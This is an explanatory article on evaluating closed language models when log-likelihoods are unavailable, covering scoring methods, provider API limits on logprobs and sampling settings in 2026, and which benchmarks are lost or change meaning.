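# Evaluating closed language models without log-likelihoods and on a limited budget

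## How likelihood scoring and generated answers work

Evaluating a language model means running it on test questions with known answers and turning the results into a score. Evaluators mostly do this in one of two ways. In likelihood scoring, they supply the candidate answers and measure the probability the model assigns to each. In generated-answer scoring, they let the model write an answer and then grade it. Generated-answer scoring works on any model that returns text, but likelihood scoring needs the model's probabilities, which evaluators cannot get for many of the strongest models.

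Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are closed models. Their makers withhold the weights (the numbers that training produces) and offer access only through an app or an API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as those in the Llama and Qwen families, and read every probability the model computes.

### Tokens and log-likelihood

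A language model works on tokens, chunks of text that range from a single character to a whole word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Different model families use different tokenizers, so the same sentence may be 12 tokens for one model and 15 for another. Given a sequence of tokens, the model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token " Paris" should get most of the probability.

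To generate text, software picks one token from that distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Scoring a text that already exists involves no picking. The evaluator only needs the probability the model gave to each token that actually comes next. For a prompt $x$ and a text $y$ with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the log-likelihood of $y$ is

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}).$$

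Each term in the sum is a logprob. Probabilities are below 1, so logprobs are negative, and a total closer to zero means the text is more probable.

The sum adds the log-probability of $y_1$ given the prompt, then of $y_2$ given the prompt and $y_1$, and so on through the text. The evaluator supplies $y_1$, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have chosen it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that a single run over the prompt and text together gives the model's predictions at every position, so each candidate answer needs at most one call. A one-token candidate can need no extra call, because its probability is already in the distribution that follows the prompt.

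### Choosing between candidate answers

A likelihood task scores each candidate this way and treats the highest-scoring one as the model's answer. Accuracy is then the share of questions on which the correct candidate wins. Take a question with two candidate endings and these logprobs (natural logarithms, invented figures):

| | Tokens | Logprobs | Sum | Mean per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending A | 4 | −2.0, −1.0, −1.8, −1.2 | −6.0 | −1.5 |
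| Ending B | 8 | −2.1, −0.9, −1.3, −0.6, −1.5, −0.4, −1.2, −0.8 | −8.8 | −1.1 |

A has the higher sum because the whole string is about 16 times as probable as B ($e^{2.8} \approx 16$), but B has the higher per-token mean. If B is the correct ending, the model gets the question wrong under the sum and right under the mean, even though its probabilities are the same.

Both rules are defensible. The sum is the log of the probability that the model, sampling from the prompt, would produce exactly that ending. But every additional token adds another negative number, so a long candidate tends to lose to a short one regardless of content. The usual remedy is to divide by length, but Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that this frequently over-corrects and favours long answers. Oostermeijer instead proposes a Bayesian score with an explicit prior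 over answer length.

The per-token mean also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a second model assigns the same two totals, −6.0 and −8.8, but its tokenizer splits ending A into 6 tokens instead of 4. A's mean is now −1.0, which is higher than B's. Both models assign the same probabilities to the two strings, but ranking by per-token mean produces a different answer for each model. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, leaves per-token scores out of its evaluation software for this reason. Dividing by the number of characters or bytes avoids the problem.

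A different correction subtracts the candidate's log-likelihood without the question, $\log P(a \mid x) - \log P(a)$, so that a stock phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common. This requires an extra call per candidate. OpenAI used it for GPT-3 on three benchmarks (ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE). According to EleutherAI, the only reason OpenAI gave for choosing those three was that the correction improved performance.

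Researchers often publish scores without stating which rule they used, and even a named metric can be ambiguous. In EleutherAI's software, `acc` uses the summed log-likelihood and `acc_norm` normalises it by length. Biderman and colleagues describe `acc_norm` as dividing by bytes, but the current code, as documented in lm-evaluation-harness' *Metrics*, divides by characters and has a separate `acc_bytes` metric. The two normalisations give the same result on plain English text, where each character takes one byte, but can differ when the candidates mix scripts or symbols.

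The evaluator also decides what the candidates are. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares three layouts. A cloze prompt contains only the question, and the candidates are the full answer texts. A multiple-choice prompt also lists the answers with letters, and the candidates are the letters. A hybrid prompt lists the answers without letters and uses the full texts as candidates. Letters remove the length problem because each is normally one token long, but the model has to connect each answer to its label, which weaker models often fail to do. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with mostly four options, Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 50.1% with the cloze layout and 72.4% with letters, while GPT-NeoX-20B fell from 38.0% to 26.6%, close to guessing.

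Choices like these can change which model scores higher. Qian and colleagues scored six small Norwegian models under two plausible set-ups and got largely reversed rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.6 (1 means the same order, −1 the exact reverse). The set-ups differed in five respects, including layout and normalisation, so the result does not show which difference caused the reversal. Still, a likelihood score should not be treated as the model's "true" score, or generated answers as a noisy substitute for it.

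### Perplexity

Some tests have no candidate answers at all and measure how well a model predicts ordinary text, such as news articles or code. The standard measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative logprob over the $N$ tokens of the text:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better. If a whole text had an average log-likelihood of −1.1 per token, as ending B does, its perplexity would be about 3.0, as if the model were guessing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Since $N$ counts tokens, perplexities from models with different tokenizers are not comparable. Bits per byte solves this by dividing the total negative log-likelihood by the text's length in bytes, and by $\ln 2$ to convert to bits.

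### What the evaluation harness requests from a model

EleutherAI's software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, is an open-source library that runs a large collection of benchmarks on almost any model. It is a convenient map of the field because every benchmark in it comes down to a few kinds of request. lm-evaluation-harness' *Custom Model Backend* lists three that a model must support:

| Request | The harness sends | The model returns | Typical use |
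|---|---|---|---|
| `loglikelihood` | A context and a continuation | The continuation's log-likelihood, and whether always taking the most probable token would produce it | Multiple-choice benchmarks such as HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande; predicting the last word of a passage |
| `loglikelihood_rolling` | One whole text | The log-likelihood of the entire text | Perplexity and bits per byte on a collection of documents |
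| `generate_until` | A prompt and generation settings | Text, up to a stop sequence or a maximum length | Mathematics with free-form answers, translation, summarisation |

A multiple-choice question with four options becomes four `loglikelihood` requests, one per option.

All three requests work with an open-weight model on the evaluator's own machine. Over an API, which requests work depends on the endpoint, the address that accepts a given kind of request. A completion endpoint takes a single string and continues it. A chat endpoint takes a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "assistant", and returns a reply. According to lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend*, log-likelihood and multiple-choice tasks, including the exam benchmark MMLU, run only on completion endpoints. On a chat endpoint, the harness can only request generated text.

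### Prompt scoring and output logprobs

These tasks require a completion endpoint that returns logprobs for text the evaluator wrote, which is called prompt scoring. Many APIs advertised as supporting logprobs return them only for text the model generated.

NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes how prompt scoring works over an API. The evaluator sends the question and one candidate answer as a single text, requests logprobs, and turns on the `echo` option, which makes the server return the input tokens and their logprobs along with the output. The evaluator's software must then tokenize the same text with a copy of the model's tokenizer to find where the answer begins. It adds up the logprobs from that point on.

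vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, makes the distinction explicit by having two settings. `logprobs` returns figures for each output token and `prompt_logprobs` for each prompt token. In the chat format that OpenAI established and many other providers copy, the standard logprobs option covers generated tokens only; FuriosaAI's *OpenAI-Compatible API with Logprobs* lists logprobs for prompt tokens as a vLLM extension.

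Output logprobs are a poor substitute for the log-likelihood of a candidate answer. Suppose the question is how to keep a cut apple from browning, and one candidate answer is "Brush it with lemon juice", but the model's reply begins with "Squeeze". The API returns the logprob of "Squeeze" and perhaps those of the five most likely alternatives at that position, which may not include "Brush". Even if they do, every later logprob in the response is conditioned on "Squeeze", so the evaluator cannot get the probability of "it" after "Brush" and cannot sum the logprobs of the candidate's tokens.

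An evaluator can rank candidates from output logprobs alone only if each candidate is one token long. For example, if the options are the letters A to D, all four must appear among the alternatives at the first position of the reply. This works for some multiple-choice tests, but not for full-text answers or perplexity.

### Generated answers

Likelihood scoring became standard when most tested models were base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. A base model asked to reply with a single letter may write more exam questions instead, but likelihood scoring still produces a usable result. It also avoids having to extract an answer from generated text, and the score is repeatable because nothing is sampled.

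Scoring generated answers takes more steps than likelihood scoring. The evaluator sends the question, usually with instructions on how to format the answer, and the model writes a reply. A rule or program then extracts the answer from the reply, and a grader compares it with the correct one. The rule might take the letter after "The answer is" for a multiple-choice question, or the last number in the reply for a mathematics problem.

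Any of these steps can cause a correct answer to be missed. For example, if a model correctly replies "C, because the matrix is singular", a rule that searches for "The answer is" finds nothing. Biderman and colleagues warn that extraction rules can favour models whose replies happen to resemble the format the test's creators had in mind. Without the raw replies, readers cannot tell wrong answers from answers in the wrong format. However, scoring generated answers tests the model in roughly the way people use it, unlike likelihood scoring.

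Some published tables combine results from both methods. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, tested models on 1,500 graduate-level mathematics questions with three options each. They scored the open-weight models by length-normalised log-likelihood. They could not get probabilities from the closed models, so they told those models to return only an option number inside a tag and marked replies in any other format wrong. The best closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 90.9%, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, scored 89.4%. The 1.5-point gap is hard to interpret because it combines a difference between models with a difference between methods, and readers cannot separate the two using the table alone.

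### Items, repeats and prompt templates

An item is one question or test case in a benchmark. A prompt template is the fixed wording and layout the evaluator puts around each item, such as "Question:", then the question, then "Answer:" on a new line. A repeat is one of several replies from the same model to the same item with the same template. Repeats differ because generation usually involves chance. The temperature setting controls how much chance is involved, and at zero the software takes the most probable token at every step.

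The three numbers multiply, so a test with 500 items, 3 templates and 4 repeats takes 6,000 generations per model. It still covers only 500 questions, and the extra replies cannot show how the model would do on others. Additional repeats show how much the model's answers to the same question vary by chance, and additional templates show how much the score depends on wording. Likelihood scoring doesn't need repeats because it involves no sampling, but it depends on the template as much as generation does.

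According to *Scoring & Metrics*, lm-evaluation-harness scores only the first repeat of each item by default. An evaluator who requests 64 repeats without changing this default pays for 64 replies per item but gets a score based on one.

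## Checking what an API returns

Before testing a closed model, an evaluator should find out which requests its API accepts. Six test calls are enough, and they cost almost nothing compared with a benchmark run. The documentation alone is not enough, because support for a setting can depend on the model, the endpoint and the other settings in the request. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for its chat endpoint, warns that parameter support differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models. A reasoning model works through a problem in text, much of it hidden from the user, before it writes its answer. Developers can turn this reasoning off in some models but not in others.

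### Six test calls

| Test | What to send | Pass if | What a pass permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt scoring | A short sentence to a completion endpoint, with `echo` and `logprobs` on | Every input token after the first has a logprob | Likelihood tasks and perplexity |
| 2. Output logprobs | A four-option question to answer with one letter, asking for 20 alternatives | The letters appear with logprobs at the first position of the reply | Ranking one-token answers |
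| 3. Logprobs with reasoning | The same question, with reasoning at the level planned for the run | The same | Logprobs for the answer the model gives after reasoning |
| 4. Logprobs with structured output | The same question, with a required format that allows only A, B, C or D | The list of logprobs is not empty | Ranking letters without answer extraction |
| 5. Temperature | An open-ended request, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at the default | Replies at 0 are nearly identical and the others vary | Nearly repeatable answers |
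| 6. Prefill | A question, plus the first words of the model's reply | The reply carries on from those words | An answer at a known position |

Structured output forces the reply into a format the evaluator specifies. Prefill means writing the start of the model's reply, for example "The answer is (", so that the next token should be a letter.

For the first test, the body of the request can be as short as this, plus the model's name:

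```json
{"prompt": "The capital of France is Paris", "echo": true, "logprobs": 1, "max_tokens": 1}
```

The response should contain a logprob for each token of the sentence except the first, which has nothing before it. As a quick check on the numbers, replacing "Paris" with "Tuesday" should sharply lower the logprob of the last word. If the response contains a logprob only for the token the model added at the end, the API provides output logprobs but not prompt scoring.

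The second test requests 20 alternatives for only four letters because variants such as "A" and " A" are often separate tokens that take up places in the list. A letter missing from the list is less probable than every token on it. If the lowest logprob listed is −9, the missing letter has a probability below $e^{-9}$, about 0.0001. The model's top choice can therefore be found from a list with only one of the letters, but ranking all four options requires all four letters to be listed.

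A pass on the third test means less than it seems to. When a model reasons before answering, the logprob of its answer depends on the reasoning it happened to write. For a question $x$, an answer $a$ and possible reasoning texts $r$,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r).$$

A single call gives $P(a \mid x, r)$ for one chain of reasoning $r$. After reasoning that leads to C, a model will usually put nearly all its probability on C, even if half of its attempts would have ended at B. Estimating $P(a \mid x)$ therefore requires repeated calls.

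If evaluators can't set the temperature, they have to test the model at the setting its maker chose, and every score includes some chance variation. Even at temperature 0, a few replies may differ between runs, so the fifth test compares two sets of replies instead of expecting them to match exactly.

If an API passes both the second and the sixth tests, the evaluator can use a slow substitute for prompt scoring. The evaluator prefills the candidate answer one token at a time and looks up the next token in the list of alternatives. An eight-token answer takes eight calls, and the method fails if any token is missing from the list.

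### Requests that fail without an error

A success code does not prove that a setting took effect. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users compared GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on the company's Responses endpoint, where `include` turns logprobs on and `top_logprobs` sets the number of alternatives. With `top_logprobs` alone, all four models returned the success code 200 but no logprobs. With both settings and one alternative, all four returned logprobs. With two or more alternatives (five was the most tested), GPT-5.1 still returned logprobs, but the other three returned a server error. In a later test, GPT-5.4 returned 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini failed on the same call.

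These results come from a few users, and OpenAI may have fixed the fault since. But a test of GPT-5.2 with one alternative would have passed, and the evaluator would have found out only during the real run that the model could not rank four letters. The test call should therefore use exactly the settings planned for the run.

Requiring structured output can also make logprobs disappear. A user in the thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* sent GPT-5.1 the word "Hello!" and got nine logprobs with a free-form reply, but an empty list when they required JSON. GPT-4.1 returned logprobs even when JSON was required.

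If an API returns an empty list of logprobs, a script that adds them up without checking how many there are will get 0. A logprob of 0 means a probability of 1, so the script will record the model as completely certain.

Services that pass requests from the evaluator to the provider can also hide failures. OpenRouter, which does this for many companies' models, tells its users that temperature, `top_p` and `top_k` "will be ignored" for Claude Opus 4.7. `top_p` restricts sampling to the most probable tokens that together reach a given share of the probability, and `top_k` restricts it to the *k* most probable tokens. An evaluator who set temperature to 0 through OpenRouter could report a setting that never took effect.

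An API reply that looks normal may be a refusal or come from a different model. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a request blocked by a safety classifier still returns the success code 200, and the stop reason shows the refusal. LiteLLM's *Day 0 Support* says that Opus 4.8 answers requests to Fable 5 that are flagged for cybersecurity or biology. The test script should save the complete response, including the stop reason and any model name, so that the evaluator can check for such cases.

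### How prompt scoring disappeared

OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) and AI21 Labs' Jurassic-1 (2021) both gave outside researchers probabilities for text the researchers chose. Developers reported that in October 2023 OpenAI stopped returning logprobs for supplied text on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model on its completion endpoint. That left only two base models, babbage-002 and davinci-002, that still did. OpenAI then added logprobs to its chat endpoint, but only for generated tokens.

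According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retired models, the company shut down the original GPT-3 models on 4 January 2024 and recommended babbage-002 and davinci-002 as replacements for the base versions. In September 2025, it scheduled both replacements and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct for shutdown on 28 September 2026. By 18 November 2026, OpenAI no longer had them on its list of upcoming shutdowns, which suggests that it retired them on schedule. Retired models no longer accept requests through the standard API, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

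Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) wrote in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that they knew of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that provides probabilities for tokens the user selects. When the paper appeared in March, babbage-002 and davinci-002 were still on sale. If `echo` still worked on those two models, as it did after the 2023 change, Michaelov and colleagues overlooked them.

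The statement was probably too strong when it was published, because the two models were separate from GPT-3 and arrived later. One could still count them as GPT-3, since OpenAI offered them as its replacements. The statement appears to have been true of OpenAI's models since 28 September. The exception also had little practical value by then, because both models were far weaker than the strongest closed models of 2026.

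### Access by provider in late 2026

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, did not return logprobs when it came out, according to a user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. GPT-5.1 partly restored access, giving output logprobs when the developer sets reasoning effort to `none`. The October 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists `none` as a reasoning effort option for GPT-5.6 as well.

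OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* (25 November 2026 version) tells developers to remove logprobs, temperature and `top_p` from any request with reasoning on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning off, so neither can return logprobs. OpenAI's *Changelog* entry of 3 September confirms this for Astra. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, which implies that they accept logprobs and temperature in that mode. The guide covers models up to GPT-6.1, so newer models need their own test.

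An evaluator can therefore get logprobs from this family only by running Terra, GPT-6 Sol or Luna without reasoning. This leaves out GPT-6.1 Sol and also Astra, the strongest model in the guide. It also means testing GPT-6 Sol in a mode that many of its users never choose, and the models may rank differently than they would with reasoning on.

The request should always set the reasoning effort. Terra's default is `medium`, so reasoning is on if the request leaves the setting out. Defaults also change between versions. A user in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* found that when the request leaves out reasoning, GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature and GPT-5.5 does not. At least some models return an error when they reject a temperature. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user who tried 0.1 on GPT-5 nano got an error that the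 model supports only the default value, 1.

OpenAI also plans to shut down its older chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and GPT-5.1 on 1 April. GPT-4.1 is the model that still returned logprobs with structured output in the forum test. Before choosing a model, an evaluator can use a script to check for a `shutdown_date` in OpenAI's list of models.

OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since 22 October 2026, uses GPT-6 Luna to turn text and images into typed answers, with up to 400 questions per request. It could suit multiple-choice items, but OpenAI's announcements don't mention probabilities, so a test call is worth making to see whether the API returns them.

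Anthropic's Claude models give text only. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, which run to 9 November 2026, announce no logprobs option, and the team behind the CompMath-MCQ comparison could not get probabilities from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has also reduced control over sampling in steps:

- Anthropic allowed either temperature or `top_p` on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but not both.
- On Claude Fable 5, AWS accepts a temperature of 1.0 or none at all, requires `top_p` to be at least 0.99 if set, and does not support `top_k`.
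- Claude Sonnet 5.5, released on 28 September 2026, returns an error for sampling settings and for prefill, according to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*.
- Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October, can return an error for the same settings, so scripts written for Haiku 4.5 may break.

Reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, is always on in Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. In Sonnet 5.5, the `between_tools` setting turns off the thinking before an answer if effort is `high` or lower. Since October, Anthropic's Models API has listed which of these options each model accepts, so a script can check them without a trial request.

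Some errors come from the evaluator's own software. On 20 August, Anthropic removed the `temperature`, `top_p` and `top_k` parameters from version 1.0 of its Python library, along with the old text completion interface. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts a non-default temperature, so if a script that sets one fails, the cause may be the library rather than the model. An evaluator can check by sending the same request directly to the API.

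For tasks that relied on prefill, Anthropic suggests moving the text into the user's message. To resume an interrupted reply, for example, the developer quotes what the model had written and asks it to continue. This works for many applications, but it is a different test for an evaluator because the quoted words are now part of a request. The model may repeat them, rephrase them or add an introduction before it continues.

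Google introduced output logprobs for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service in July 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) showed how to request 1 to 20 alternatives from Gemini 2.5 Flash with structured output on. In Dong's example, the model labels a lukewarm restaurant review "Neutral" with a logprob of −0.0214 (a probability of about 98%), compared with −4.8219 (about 0.8%) for "Positive" and −5.6293 (about 0.4%) for "Negative".

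Newer Gemini models have stopped returning logprobs. In August 2026, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in a thread titled *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. Someone replied that 3.x models no longer return logprobs and that this is intended. It is unclear from the thread whether that person speaks for Google, but the API's behaviour supports the answer. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests to two preview models worked until one day they returned the error "Logprobs is not supported for this model". Another user in that thread lost logprobs on Gemini 2.5 too, though J_Kvt could still get them from 2.5 Flash.

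Neither thread covers Gemini 4, and an evaluator should not assume that it behaves like the 3.x models. xAI's Grok also needs testing. Until the evaluator has run the test calls, the only safe plan for either model is one that needs only text.

Open-weight models hosted by a third party fall between these cases. Michaelov and colleagues name Hugging Face Inference as a host that provides logprobs and control over generation. Prompt scoring depends on the host's software and on which settings the host exposes to customers. A host may run vLLM, which supports `prompt_logprobs`, without exposing that setting. If the first test fails, the evaluator can try another host or run the same weights on a rented machine, which isn't possible with a closed model.

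### Why providers restrict access

The providers don't explain these limits in their notices. OpenAI's API has rejected some requests with the message that logprobs "are not supported with reasoning models", and the forum reply about Gemini doesn't include a reason either.

The rest is inference. Companies may withhold probabilities partly to make their models harder to copy. They may fix the temperature because they tuned their reasoning models to work at one setting, and because supporting fewer settings takes less work to maintain. A user in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* suspects that OpenAI had already altered the logprobs it returned, to hide special tokens and very improbable choices. The user offers no evidence, but nobody outside OpenAI can check the logprobs against the model's weights.

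### Four levels of access

The test calls place each model at one of four levels. Each level allows everything in the rows above it.

| Level | What the evaluator can read | What it adds | Examples in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | The reply | Generated-answer scoring | Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.x |
| Output logprobs | Logprobs of generated tokens and perhaps some alternatives | Ranking one-token answers; a measure of the model's confidence in what it wrote | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off, according to OpenAI's guide |
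| Prompt scoring | Logprobs of any text the evaluator supplies | Likelihood tasks with answers of any length; perplexity | Open-weight models on a host that exposes vLLM's `prompt_logprobs` or an equivalent |
| Weights | The full probability distribution at every position, and the model's internal states | Dual scoring without a host's limits; a fixed copy for later replication | Llama and Qwen models on the evaluator's own machine |

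## Comparisons that cannot be run without log-likelihoods

If a model returns only text, an evaluator has to drop some benchmarks and reinterpret others. Some scores measure the probability the model assigns to particular texts, which a written reply cannot provide. Others use probabilities only to pick an answer, which the model could write instead, and the rest do not use probabilities.

| Without log-likelihoods | Evaluations | What the score uses |
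|---|---|---|
| Lost | Perplexity and bits per byte; BLiMP; CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet; surprisal studies; contamination tests that compare likelihoods; calibration from token probabilities | The probabilities of particular texts |
| Runnable, with a changed meaning | HellaSwag; WinoGrande; TruthfulQA's multiple-choice scores; MMLU scored by likelihood | The most probable candidate, treated as the model's answer |
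| Unaffected | Code, mathematics and other tasks marked on the generated answer | Text the model wrote |

The table describes text-only models. An API that returns output logprobs saves a few entries, such as calibration on one-letter answers.

### Lost evaluations

Perplexity and bits per byte average the logprobs of every token in a document the model did not write. The document comes with no question, so an evaluator cannot score the model's answer instead.

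BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, tests grammar with pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". A model passes an item if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so length and vocabulary can't explain much of the difference in probability. An evaluator could instead show the model both sentences and ask which is better English. That works on any API, but it tests how well the model judges sentences rather than which one it is more likely to write.

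Michaelov and colleagues give a similar example about physical common sense. In it, Marissa forgot her pillow on a camping trip, so she filled an old sweater with something. The test is whether a model gives "leaves", which is unusual but possible, a higher probability than "water", which wouldn't work. A generated continuation shows only the model's choice, perhaps "clothes", and not which of the other two words it gives a higher probability.

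CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet use paired texts to test for social bias. CrowS-Pairs matches a sentence expressing a stereotype with a near-copy about a different group, and reports how often the model gives the stereotype the higher probability. A score of 50% means no overall tendency. StereoSet adds an unrelated option to check basic language ability. Neither test has a correct answer for the model to write. If an evaluator asks a chat model which sentence is more likely, the model may refuse or answer as its developer trained it to answer about stereotypes, and this response can differ from the associations in its probabilities.

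The surprisal of a word is its negative log-probability in context. Psycholinguists compare it with how long people take to read the word, so they need the surprisal of every word their participants read.

Some contamination tests use likelihoods to check for signs that a model trained on a benchmark. One method compares the log-likelihood of the questions in their published order with that of shuffled orders. A model that never saw the file should not assign a higher likelihood to the published order. Without log-likelihoods, an evaluator can still give a closed model half a question and ask for the rest. If the model fails to complete it, that is only weak evidence that it never saw the question, because developers can train a model not to recite text.

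### Evaluations that change their meaning

Each HellaSwag question gives the start of a passage and four possible endings. The usual version scores the likelihood of each ending separately. Without log-likelihoods, a closed model has to be shown all four endings together and asked to choose one, so clues that appear only when the endings are compared can help it.

WinoGrande changes more when the model has to generate its answer. Each item is a sentence with a blank and two candidate words, such as "The vase fell because the ___ was uneven" with "vase" and "shelf". EleutherAI's harness puts each word in the blank and compares the log-likelihoods of the text that follows, here "was uneven". The generated version asks the model to name the missing word, which is how a person would take the test.

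TruthfulQA asks questions that people often answer with a popular misconception. Its MC1 score checks whether the most probable of the listed answers is the true one, and a model can make that choice in text. MC2 allows several true answers and measures the share of the total probability that goes to them. A text reply such as "B" doesn't give these probabilities, so MC2 is almost impossible to compute without log-likelihoods.

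MMLU changes least when adapted for a closed model if the likelihood version already lists the options and compares the probabilities of their letters. The closed model is given the same question and options, and generates a letter. Answer extraction and any reasoning before the answer can still change the score.

The lack of log-likelihoods does not affect tasks scored on the generated text, such as code run against tests, mathematics problems with a final answer, translation and summarization. Evaluators can run these tasks the same way on closed and open-weight models, which makes them the natural core of a comparison.

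### Why sampling cannot recover a log-likelihood

An evaluator might hope to estimate a probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often a given text comes back. If the text has probability $p$, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ draws is $1-(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 95% gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

A text with a probability of 1% takes about 300 draws. A 20-token sentence with a geometric mean probability of 0.1 per token has $p = 0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$, so it takes about $3 \times 10^{20}$ draws, or more than nine million years at a million draws a second. Someone with the weights can compute the exact probability in one run of the model.

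Seeing the sentence once would not measure its probability well. Estimating a small $p$ to within 10% takes roughly $100/p$ draws. A BLiMP item needs two such estimates, one for each sentence in the pair, and in practice neither sentence would appear in the samples.

Repeated sampling can estimate the probability that a closed model gives a short answer, such as a multiple-choice letter, but not the probability of a particular sentence. With $n$ draws, the estimate of a probability $p$ has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If a model answers "C" with probability 0.3, 100 draws estimate that probability with a standard error of about 0.046.

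Wu and Hilton (2024) describe the same barrier in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. When a probability is far below $1/n$, the average of $n$ samples is almost always 0, so it cannot distinguish $10^{-10}$ from $10^{-20}$. They sampled inputs rather than outputs, but the arithmetic is the same. They needed about 4.3 billion samples to establish the true values of probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. With only 65,536 model calls, their estimation methods did better than plain sampling, but those methods use the model's gradients or internal values. The newer method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does too, so none of these methods helps with a closed model.

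If an API accepts prefill but returns no logprobs, the evaluator can still estimate a sentence's probability by repeatedly sampling the next token at each position and multiplying the estimated token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.1, 900 draws per position estimate each probability with a relative standard error of 10%. A 20-token sentence then takes 18,000 draws, and its log-likelihood has a standard error of about 0.45. But real sentences contain improbable tokens, and minimal pairs include them by design. If "have" has a probability of 0.0001 after "Every child", a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 30,000 draws. The method also requires a model that continues the supplied text without reasoning first.

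When a model reasons before answering, a returned logprob reflects only one chain of reasoning. Repeatedly sampling a short answer covers many chains, but neither method works for a long document. Even an API that scored full prompts would give the model's perplexity only without reasoning or after one particular chain of reasoning.

### Asking is not the same as measuring

Since a closed model can answer questions about language, an evaluator could ask it which sentence or word is more likely. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested whether this gives the same result as reading the probabilities. For the text "The keys to the cabinet", the direct method compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. The prompted method quotes the text, asks which word is most likely to come next, and compares the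 two words as answers. If the model could report its own probabilities perfectly, the results would match.

Hu and Levy tried three prompt styles on six models, three from OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series and three from Google's small Flan-T5 series. The tasks were predicting a word, choosing the more plausible of two words, judging one sentence and choosing between two sentences. Measuring the models' probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as prompting or better. The two methods agreed less as the task and prompt moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that failing a prompted test does not prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

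Part of the problem is that a prompted model also has to understand the question, compare the options and answer in the right form. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found that these demands lowered small models' scores more than large models'. They tested 13 open-weight base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The score gap between the easier and harder evaluation methods shrank significantly with model size in three of four areas: word prediction, grammar and analogies between rows of digits. The analogy test is the most relevant here because its harder version only required the model to write the answer instead of choosing it from a list. Ordinary generated-answer scoring can therefore hide some of a small model's ability too.

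In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open-weight models and found that those under 70 billion parameters judged grammar better by direct probability, while those at or above 70 billion did better by prompting. Most models were accurate under both methods, but the methods often disagreed about individual items, with a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). A model's prompted answers also matched its own probabilities no better than they would be expected to match those of a very similar model, so Song and colleagues found no sign that the models were reading off their own probabilities when they answered.

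Which method works better depends on more than model size. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 models on emphasis that changes meaning. Suppose Mary gave her teacher and a friend a book each, and gave her teacher nothing else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true and "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false. String probabilities beat chance for every model. But the best result, 95.3%, came from asking Gemma 4 31B to choose between the two sentences, and the larger Gemma 4 models did much better this way than by probability.

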